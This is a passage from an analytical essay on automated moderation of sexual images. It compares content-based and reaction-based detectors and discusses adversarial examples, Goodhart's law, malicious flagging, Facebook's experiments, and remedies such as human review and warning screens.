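A network that predicts reactions still computes its answer from pixels. Let r(x) be the predicted share of viewers who would mind picture x, and let τ be the threshold for flagging it. An adversarial example is then a perturbation δ, with every |δᵢ| ≤ ε, for which

r(x) > τ > r(x + δ),

although viewers mind the altered picture as much as the original. This is the same problem as before with a different output. The argument that tiny pixel changes add up never depended on what the score was for.

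Labeling images by viewers' reactions probably wouldn't remove non-robust features either. If a faint speckle helps predict nudity, and nudity helps predict that viewers will mind, then the speckle also helps predict that they will mind. Many emotion predictors, including EmoNet, reuse object-recognition networks, so an attack that distorts those networks' features will distort any score computed from them.

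There is little direct evidence on how robust these predictors are, because few, if any, published studies test image-emotion models with small perturbations. In the closest test, which used visible changes, Doulfoukar, Mertens and Vennekens (*EmoCAM*, 2024) pasted a rugby ball over one person's head in a photograph that EmoNet had rated 93% "joy". EmoNet then rated it 66% "excitement". With the ball just to the right of the face, joy and excitement were almost tied, at 44% and 42%.

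They had picked the ball because sports equipment often accompanied "excitement", which they had found by using a program that names objects together with maps of which parts of a picture influenced EmoNet. They then pasted a rugby ball, a football and a lotus flower at 17 positions in each of nearly 26,000 photographs. The flower changed the fewest labels. "Excitement" was the most common new label at seven of the 17 positions for the football and at none for the flower.

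The rugby-ball answer may not have been wrong. Viewers might well find a photograph of someone with a ball for a head more exciting than the original, but nobody asked them. A more worrying result is that two of the five mapping methods linked pillows with "sexual desire", the same kind of shortcut as linking grass with cows. If the link is real, a detector trained only on labels about feelings could score an empty bedroom too high.

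Research on music suggests that training a model to predict emotions does not in itself protect it from adversarial examples. *Are Inherently Interpretable Models More Robust?* (2025) tested models that predict emotions such as tension and tenderness from recordings. Adversarial changes to the recordings moved an ordinary network's predictions far from their original values, but had less effect on a network with adversarial training and on one whose intermediate steps people could interpret. Both defenses therefore seem to help with emotion prediction too. Vision-language models are probably also vulnerable. If an attack like Zhang and colleagues' makes a model describe the wrong picture, the model will presumably predict the wrong reaction.

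Measuring real viewers' reactions would mostly avoid the problem, though perturbations slightly influence people too. But somebody would have to see every picture, which defeats much of the purpose of a filter. Reliable measurements would also require many viewers. Suppose 20% of people would mind a certain picture. With 20 viewers, the measured share would typically be off by about 9 percentage points, and reducing that to 3 points would take nearly 180 viewers. A site with a million uploads a day would need 20 million viewings a day for even the rougher estimate. In practice, an operator would measure reactions to a sample and train a network to predict the rest, and that network would again be vulnerable to adversarial examples.

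### Pictures made to produce a feeling

An operator would also have to deal with people who alter pictures to change how viewers react. Programs for this already exist, mostly for art and film. According to the short history in *EmoStory* (2026), early ones changed colours or applied the style of another picture, and later ones changed what the picture shows.

*EMOVIS* (2026) is an example of the first approach. It adjusts only settings such as colour, contrast and sharpness to fit an emotion. Viewers preferred the adjusted version to a neutral one in 87% of trials when the chosen emotion matched the scene, but in only 24% when it didn't. But they were choosing the version that best suited a cinematic story, so the result doesn't measure how strongly they felt.

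The abstract images that divided viewers into two camps contain no recognizable objects. Marczak-Czajka and colleagues made them by repeatedly altering an image to excite one layer of an object-recognition network. Some moved viewers' valence or affective arousal clearly away from neutral. Hue and two measures of visual clutter accounted for 37% of the variance in affective arousal but almost none of the variance in valence. People responded to these pictures even though a content list would have nothing to record about them, which is good evidence for part of the proposal.

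Other programs rely on an automatic measure of emotion. *MUSE* (2025) steers an image generator by adjusting part of its input until a loss function indicates the desired emotion, which is close to what an attacker does to a classifier. The higher score is right if the picture really does evoke more of the emotion, but if only the score has changed, the picture is an adversarial example. The score can't show which has happened, so developers have to ask people. *EmoSpace* (2026) reports a study in which 28 people ranked its pictures against those of five other methods, and its pictures came first on average for emotional accuracy. But a ranking shows only which method did best, and all six could have left the viewers unmoved.

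To be useful for moderation, a reaction detector would have to register changes in lighting or colour that really alter how viewers feel, while ignoring changes that affect only its own score. Detecting content is easier, because warmer light doesn't change whether a picture shows a nude.

### Harms that don't depend on the viewer

Sharing some pictures is wrong however viewers react to them. If a man shows the neighbours explicit photographs that his wife meant only for him, he wrongs her even if they enjoy the pictures. On Rea's account, the photographs aren't pornography in this case, because the neighbours aren't the audience they were made for. The law treats sharing such images without consent as a separate matter. Richard Nelson LLP, a British law firm, lists sharing private sexual images without consent among current offences, alongside sending people sexual images they didn't ask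 for. In the United States, Fox News reported that the House had passed a bill, since signed into law, against sharing intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones.

Neither a content detector nor a reaction detector can tell whether the woman in an intimate photograph agreed to its being shared. Two copies can have the same pixels and evoke the same response even if she agreed to the sharing of only one. A content detector can at least find pictures that show nudity so that somebody can check for consent, but a reaction detector might let through, without that check, the ones that viewers don't mind.

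### The best reply on each side

Supporters of the proposal can concede most of this. Content detectors are also open to adversarial examples and can't detect consent either, so neither problem is a reason to prefer them. The few employees who write a content list also decide whose reactions count, but they do it by guessing and without saying so. If a company treats women's chests differently from men's because it believes viewers mind them more, it ought to find out whether they do, and which viewers. This seems right, and it is the best argument for collecting reactions.

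The strongest reply in favor of content rules is that people can follow them. The U.S. Supreme Court required states to define the forbidden conduct specifically so that dealers would have fair notice. A photographer can check whether a picture shows a nipple, and can appeal if the detector got it wrong, but she can't check how 300 strangers would feel about it. Those feelings may also include prejudice. If enough raters dislike seeing two men kiss, a reaction detector will flag the kiss, whereas a content rule can treat all kisses alike. The builder could correct for this by ignoring some reactions, but deciding which pictures people are entitled to mind would mean writing a content policy again.

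Viewers' reactions therefore seem more useful for writing the rules than for judging each picture. If a company surveyed a broad sample of people about Hive's categories and found that hardly anyone minded a shirtless man, it could change the definition and still use a detector that looks for depicted content. Reactions are a better basis for judging pictures in a personal filter that blurs them only for the user who switched it on, because the filter is meant to match that user's reactions and nobody else loses access. But one person's reactions are much harder to predict than an average, so the filter would have to learn from its user's own choices.

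A direct comparison of the two designs would help, but nobody seems to have published one. It would need many pictures of all four kinds, plus illusions like the hallway. Viewers and onlookers would rate them separately, once after a glimpse and again after a longer look. Researchers could then train one copy of a network on content labels and another on those ratings, and test which better predicts what a new group of people would mind.

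## Proxy targets in automated content moderation

Large platforms have long used evidence about both depicted content and viewers' reactions. They judge most sexual pictures by what the pictures show, but they also take complaints from viewers, and in 2020 Facebook trained a program to predict which posts its users would disapprove of. All of these measurements are proxies for what a platform is ultimately trying to prevent. Getting from that goal to something measurable takes several substitutions, and each one loses information.

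### One picture from purpose to removal

Suppose a woman posts a photograph of her chest after breast cancer surgery. She has a scar where one breast was removed, and her other breast is uncovered. The platform has rules like Meta's and moderates the photograph automatically.

The chain begins with a harm or offence that the platform wants to prevent, and Meta has named more than one. Its published policy, *Adult Nudity and Sexual Activity*, says that some people may be sensitive to nudity, particularly because of their culture or age. But in PBS's *Facebook releases its 27-page list of banned activities on the service*, Monika Bickert, who ran Facebook's content policy, gave a different main reason, which was that it was hard to determine the consent and age of the person in the picture. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* likewise says that Meta removes sexual imagery by default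 to keep out non-consensual and underage material. Neither aim is a strong reason to remove this photograph, because the woman is an adult who posted it herself and few of her friends are likely to object.

A platform can't directly check how viewers feel or whether the person pictured consented, so it writes rules about what reviewers can see. Facebook's early guidelines relied more on moderators' own reactions as a proxy for other people's. In The New Yorker's *Why Facebook Can't Fix Itself*, an early moderator recalls a page of guidelines that staff summarized as "If something makes you feel bad in your gut, take it down." Mark Zuckerberg explained in *A Blueprint for Content Governance and Enforcement* (2018) that the rules on graphic violence alone now listed 18 specific types of content to remove, which made decisions more consistent. Meta's nudity rule is also specific, restricting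 some pictures of female nipples but allowing photographs of mastectomy scars.

To train a detector, people apply the rule to thousands of pictures. A labeller who sees a scarred chest may have to decide in seconds what kind of operation caused the scars. Moderators at Meta have had to do the same, according to the Miami Herald, and the Oversight Board called such rapid judgements of sex and gender impractical at scale. If two out of three labellers mark a picture like the woman's as nudity, the training label becomes "nudity", with no record of the third labeller's doubt.

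A network trained on these labels gives the woman's photograph a score of 0.85. The score doesn't show whether the cause was the nipple, the amount of skin or a shortage of scars in the training pictures. The platform removes everything above 0.8, so it treats a doubtful 0.85 the same as an obvious 0.99. It removes the photograph, which its own policy allows, and tells the woman that she broke the nudity rule. This can happen even if everyone involved acts reasonably.

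### When a measure becomes a target

Errors like these would matter less if they were random and stayed the same size. Goodhart's law, popularly stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", gives a reason to expect otherwise. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several ways this happens, some of which apply directly to moderation.

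The simplest is imperfect correlation. Let G be how objectionable a picture really is and M its measured score, with

M = G + error.

A picture with a very high M probably has a high G, but probably also a positive error. If G and the error both follow bell curves around zero with the same spread, a picture with an M of 3 has an expected G of only 1.5. Every inexact measure has this problem, which is fairly mild because pictures with a higher M are still more objectionable on average.

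The problem can be much worse if a few errors are enormous. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the distribution of errors. If the tail is long enough, optimizing the measure further can be useless for the goal or even harm it. For example, suppose a detector scores a million pictures perfectly, except for 100 innocent ones that get the highest scores by mistake. An operator who removes the top 10,000 removes those 100 along with the 9,900 most objectionable pictures. A more cautious operator who removes only the top 100 removes only innocent pictures. Tom White's print *Mustard Dream* was an innocent picture that got a huge score by mistake.

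Such mistakes often happen because the relationship between a measure and its goal changes at the extremes. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low when the wind is stronger than the gauge was designed for. A detector learns how lips, skin tones and curves correlate with pornography in ordinary photographs, but that correlation may not hold for a picture made up almost entirely of those features.

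Uploaders also adapt. In another variant, someone who knows the regulator's measure picks cases where it differs from the goal. The advertisers in *Stealthy Porn* did this when they altered explicit pictures to get past detectors. Once many uploaders do it, the explicit pictures that remain on a site are disproportionately the ones the detector gets wrong, and the detector will be less accurate on this year's uploads than it was on last year's.

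People can adapt to a proxy target without deceiving anyone. Manheim and Garrabrant retell a story, possibly a legend, in which the British authorities in India paid for dead cobras and people began breeding them. Facebook created a similar incentive when it changed its news feed to encourage interaction between friends and family. According to The Wall Street Journal (2021), the company's researchers found that publishers and political parties were shifting towards outrage and sensationalism because such posts drew the comments and reactions that led to success on Facebook. Comments may have been a fair sign of friendly interaction until they also determined whose posts got an audience.

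John Maxwell (2019), in *The Goodhart Game*, objects to grouping adversarial examples with Goodhart's law. In the usual Goodhart case, the system itself picks whatever maximizes its measure, with no adversary looking for inputs it handles badly. Maxwell also shows that an attacker can easily find mistakes in any imperfect classifier by looking for inputs on which it disagrees with another classifier. If one is 99% accurate and the other, with unrelated errors, is 99.9% accurate, the first will be wrong in about 10 out of 11 disagreements.

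The distinction is useful for a program that chooses its own actions, but it matters less in moderation, because uploaders choose which pictures the detector receives. Many of them want either to get past the detector or to attract as much attention as its rules permit.

### A wrong rule or a bad detector

A platform can remove the wrong picture because its detector misapplied the policy or because the policy itself is flawed. One way to tell which is to give a careful person the picture, the written policy and plenty of time. If that person disagrees with the detector, the detector needs better training data or a better design. If they agree and the removal still defeats the policy's purpose, the policy needs to change.

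After Tumblr banned explicit content, its filter flagged pictures of sea life and of Donald Duck reading bedtime stories to his nephews, according to The MIT Press Reader. Tumblr presumably did not mean to ban these images, so the fault was in the detector. By contrast, the Oversight Board mainly criticized Meta's nudity rule for depending on a binary division between male and female bodies and for making expression harder for women and for transgender and non-binary people. Even a perfect detector would not resolve that criticism, because it would only apply the same rule more consistently.

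The Brazilian breast cancer post led to repairs to both the measurement and the rule. Following the Board's recommendations, Meta improved its detection of text on pictures. It also clarified the rule by rewording Instagram's guidelines to say that they allow photographs for breast cancer awareness.

Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that the vast majority of Facebook's mistakes came from applying the details of its policies wrongly, not from disagreements about what the policies should be. This may be true, but mistakes in applying a policy are much easier to count than mistakes in the policy itself. An audit that compares decisions with the policy will find removals the policy didn't allow, but will miss removals required by a bad rule.

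He also reported that Facebook's systems had identified 96% of the nudity that the company took down, up from almost none a few years earlier. This figure also leaves out nudity that nobody found. A photograph that the systems removed by mistake could even raise it, if the company counted that photograph as nudity.

### Pictures close to the line

Rules also affect what people post. Zuckerberg wrote that wherever Facebook drew the line between permitted and banned content, posts got more engagement on average as they came close to it, even when people said afterwards that they didn't like them. One of his examples was near-nude photographs, with revealing clothing or sexually suggestive poses, which got more engagement on average before Facebook changed how widely it distributed them.

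Zuckerberg described this pattern without saying how large it was. Engagement probably rises with how provocative a picture is, rather than with how close it is to Facebook's line, since few users know exactly where that line is. This would fit his argument against simply banning more. Under a stricter rule, milder pictures would become the most provocative ones allowed, and they would then get the most engagement.

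Facebook instead trained systems to detect borderline posts and showed such posts to fewer people. How well this works depends on how steeply the audience falls. Let x run from 0 for a plain picture to 1 for one at the line, and suppose that the response per viewer is 1 + x. If every permitted picture gets the same audience, a picture at the line gets twice the response of a plain one. Now suppose Facebook shrinks the audience in proportion to 1 − 0.6x. The total response becomes

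(1 + x)(1 − 0.6x) = 1 + 0.4x − 0.6x².

This is only 0.8 at the line, so uploaders no longer gain by going right up to it. But the response peaks at x = 1/3, about 7% higher than for a plain picture, so they still gain by posting slightly provocative pictures. To remove the incentive entirely in this example, Facebook would have to make the audience proportional to 1 − x. The numbers are invented, but any real system has to estimate x with a detector, which gives uploaders another score to work around.

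Gradual demotion makes small detection errors less serious because they change how many people see an image instead of removing it. Users couldn't easily tell what Facebook demoted until it published a list. In December 2021, Stepanov announced revised definitions of borderline content in *Sharing Our Content Distribution Guidelines*. By July 2025, Meta was describing a more personal version of demotion, in which Facebook may make a sexually suggestive photograph less visible to people who prefer not to see such content. A detector still has to classify the photograph as suggestive, but viewers' preferences now also affect who sees it.

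### Complaints from viewers

The report button, or flag, gives platforms a direct measure of viewers' reactions. *What is a flag for?* (Crawford and Gillespie, 2014) begins with a still of two men kissing from the British soap opera *EastEnders*. The man who posted it on Facebook chose it because he thought it was fairly uncontroversial. Several users flagged it as graphic sexual content, and Facebook took it down, although Hive's content definitions would have allowed it. After a public row over why straight kisses went unremarked, Facebook restored the picture and apologized.

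A flag conveys very little. On Vine, a short-video service, users could object with a single click but couldn't give a reason. Crawford and Gillespie point out that no platform offered a flag for something troubling but worth keeping. YouTube's staff had to make that judgement themselves when users heavily flagged a video of Neda, a woman shot during the 2009 protests in Iran. They decided the video broke the rules on violence but kept it up because it was newsworthy.

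Flags also give no information about the people who didn't use them, so a platform can't tell from the number of flags how many viewers were offended. Suppose a picture gets a million views and 200 flags. If one in 100 offended viewers flags it, about 20,000 people, or 2% of the audience, were offended. If one in ten does, the figure is 0.2%. If the 200 flags came from an organized group, perhaps hardly anyone else was offended.

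Organized groups have used this ambiguity for years. From 2007, bloggers behind a campaign called Operation Smackdown picked pro-Muslim YouTube videos for supporters to flag as promoting terrorism, and they celebrated each removal. In 2012, critics accused a conservative group of flagging pro-gay pages on Facebook. One of its administrators denied this and said the group had formed because gay-rights activists were flagging its members' posts. *Meta's Adversarial Threat Report* (Gleicher, 2021) describes a network in Vietnam that filed hundreds and sometimes thousands of false complaints against activists and other critics of the government. Meta removed the network under a new policy against mass reporting.

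Creators of online videos and pictures are frequent targets of malicious flagging. *The weaponization of platform governance* (Meisner, 2023) examines automated flagging intended to get their posts removed and their accounts banned. *Flagging as a silencing tool* (Are, 2024), a study of malicious flagging on Instagram and TikTok, reports that people who lose an account may never find out whether flags were responsible. A large number of flags may therefore reflect how determined the complainers are more than how offensive the picture is.

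User flags have become more important. In January 2025, Meta said that its automated systems would concentrate on severe violations, such as those involving drugs and terrorism, and that it would review less severe ones only when users reported them. Platformer's *Meta surrenders to the right on speech* suggests that this might be the most important of the changes Meta announced that day. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act requires platforms to provide an accessible, user-friendly way to flag illegal content (Sekwenz et al., 2025).

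Platforms can decide how much each flag counts. In 2014 YouTube announced a list of "super flaggers", trusted people and organizations who could flag up to 20 videos at a time. This makes flagging campaigns by strangers less effective, but it also gives a few chosen organizations, including a British police unit, more influence than ordinary viewers.

### Predicting what users would call "bad for the world"

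*Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) reports on a series of internal experiments called "P(Bad for the World)", which Facebook ran in 2020. The company asked users whether particular posts they had seen were good or bad for the world. Posts that reached many people were more likely to be rated "bad".

Engineers then used the survey answers to train a program to predict which posts users would call bad for the world, and demoted those posts in the news feed. This is the closest thing to a large trial of a reaction detector, although it wasn't specific to sexual pictures and users were asked for a judgement, not a feeling. The survey also avoided one weakness of flags because it included people who didn't object to a post.

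In early tests the program made objectionable posts less visible, as intended, but users also opened Facebook less often. Executives closely watched this measure, which the company called sessions. An internal summary described the results as good except for the fall in sessions, "which motivated us to try a different approach". In a second experiment, the team demoted more posts, but less strongly. More of the objectionable material stayed in people's feeds, sessions didn't fall, and Facebook approved the change.

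Roose and colleagues don't report how large either effect was. A company spokesman told them that Facebook never changes the news feed solely because of the effect on time spent, but the internal summary suggests that Facebook chose the weaker version because of its effect on sessions. If so, the model's predictions of users' judgements worked, and Facebook used a second proxy, sessions, to decide how far to act on them.

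The two proxies may conflict because people's behaviour conflicts with their opinions. Zuckerberg had already said that people engage with posts they later say they dislike. Sessions may reflect people's preferences more accurately, since people don't have to act on their survey answers and may say what sounds respectable. But someone who opens an app less often after its worst posts disappear may be happy with the change. To choose between the measures, Facebook would have needed to ask people which version of the feed they preferred after using both.

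Another experimental program used existing reactions to look for "hate bait", posts that don't quite break the rules on hate speech but attract a flood of hateful comments. Facebook used it on groups but not on pages. People familiar with the discussions said the policy team feared it would mainly affect right-wing publishers. Guy Rosen, the executive in charge, disputed this and said the concerns were that it could punish publishers for their followers' comments, and that anyone wanting to reduce a page's reach could fill it with toxic comments. His second objection applies to any detector that uses live reactions, because people can post reactions to manipulate it.

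### A classifier that knows what its label is for

Every system so far applies a label or a score without information about why somebody wanted it. In 2020 the researcher Stuart Armstrong imagined a classifier that had this information. He pretended to be an image classifier that wants to do what its designers meant, but warned that thinking of real AI systems this way is misleading.

The imagined classifier treats its labelled pictures as examples of a category people have in mind, not as a definition of it. Armstrong applies this idea to a real dumbbell recognizer that had learned to respond to a mixture of dumbbells and the arms holding them. The imagined classifier would list the features that could set the dumbbell pictures apart, such as metal with knobs and flexed arms. A picture of an empty-handed flexed arm would match one feature but not the other, which suggests a mistake is likely.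 The classifier could attach a warning, answer "don't know" or ask a person which feature matters.

The same procedure would help with the hallway photograph. It has large, smooth, skin-coloured surfaces like those in nudes but no face, hand or joint, so it would go to a human reviewer instead of getting a confident score.

Adversarial examples are harder for the imagined classifier to handle. It could check a picture for unusual small-scale patterns, or attack itself to learn what attacks look like. But when a perturbation changes its label from "panda" to "gibbon", it cannot determine from its own internals whether people would also call the new picture a gibbon. That would require more information about which pictures people regard as practically the same.

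One reader objected that separating an arm from a piece of metal already requires a human-like idea of what counts as a thing. Armstrong replied that the classifier only has to detect that a picture differs from its training pictures, whatever features it uses. The objection is somewhat weaker now, because vision-language models can name arms and dumbbells separately.

An operator can also give a vision-language model the reasons for a rule. Meta's *Community Standards*, in a copy from August 2026, open each policy with a rationale that an operator could use as is. A model given only a ban on nipples has no basis for treating the photograph of the mastectomy differently from any other nude. If it also has the reasons, it could infer that the woman appears to have posted the picture herself and that a warning would be enough for sensitive viewers.

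This resembles Armstrong's classifier in that the model has information about the purpose behind the labels. But stating a purpose in the instructions may have little effect on the answer. In PolicyShiftGuard's tests, several leading models of early 2026 often failed to change their decisions when the policy changed. Those tests varied the rules, not the reasons behind them, so they don't show whether adding reasons would help. Meta's two reasons can also conflict. A professional nude photograph whose subject signed a release raises no consent problem, but it may still bother a sensitive viewer.

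Armstrong's classifier is most useful because it requests human input. A model limited to "safe" or "unsafe" can't do this, however well it represents the policy's purpose, unless the operator adds a third answer and has people available to handle it. Uploaders will also adapt to models that consider reasons. If a stated educational purpose makes a model more lenient, uploaders will attach one to more pictures.

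### Repairs

A platform can combine several signals so that no single one decides. In the earlier example, a picture with a score of 3 had an expected G of 1.5. If two detectors with independent errors of that size give an average score of 3, the expected G rises to 2. But detectors often share mistakes, as they did with White's prints. A content score and a count of flags are a better pair, because a false-flagging campaign doesn't change the content score and a skin-coloured wall doesn't attract flags. Manheim and Garrabrant note that using several measures leads to much the same dynamics as using one, so uploaders would eventually adapt to the combination.

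Human review helps where a detector has applied a rule badly, but reviewers also make mistakes. Zuckerberg said that, depending on the type of content, Facebook's reviewers made the wrong decision in more than one case in ten. They reviewed over two million items a day, so an error rate of one in ten across all content would have meant more than 200,000 wrong decisions daily. Those figures are eight years old, and reviewers may have better tools now, but they still work from the written policy, so they can't do much about a bad rule.

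Appeals can repeat reviewers' mistakes. The Oversight Board considered two posts, one from India and one from Brazil, that Meta had wrongly removed. In one case, two users had reported the post and a human reviewer had confirmed the removal, treating the picture as a "creepshot", a sexualized photograph taken without the subject's knowledge. In both cases, the person who made the post appealed and lost. Meta restored the posts, with an age limit and a warning screen, only when the Board took up the cases.

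Users can also appeal more easily if they know what went wrong. After the breast cancer case, the Oversight Board recommended that Meta always tell people which rule it had applied. The Board later rated Meta's response to this recommendation as "not comprehensive".

A false alarm does less harm if the platform covers a picture and lets viewers decide whether to look than if it removes the picture. In 2017 Facebook put a warning screen over videos of Syrian children dying after a chemical attack. Bickert (2017), in *Facebook's Community Standards*, explains that the videos were deeply shocking but had also drawn the world's attention back to Syria. The published standards of August 2026 still allow some content only behind a warning screen and some only for adults. The mastectomy photograph could go behind a warning screen, and if the classifier had flagged it by mistake, viewers would have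 to tap to see it but the woman's post would stay up.

On-device nudity warnings blur incoming pictures that the phone's detector flags, and the recipient chooses whether to look. The pictures don't have to go to a company's servers for checking. The warnings also suit the evidence on viewers' reactions, because the recipient decides and the system doesn't have to predict that decision. If the detector misses a nude picture, the recipient sees it unblurred.

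A warning can attract attention. Paasonen, Jarrett and Light say that an NSFW label can add a thrill that helps a picture spread, and that repeated news of bans made Gore's Trump painting more visible. Platforms should therefore be careful about what they infer from viewers' taps, and a setting that the user chooses deliberately is a safer guide. If a system learned to stop blurring whatever its user tends to uncover, it would be optimizing engagement again, even with pictures that people later wish they hadn't seen.

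Blurring does little to protect the person in the picture. If someone shares an intimate photograph of a woman without her consent, each viewer who uncovers it harms her, and the platform has to take it down. A complaint from her can be more informative than any classifier score, because she knows whether she consented.
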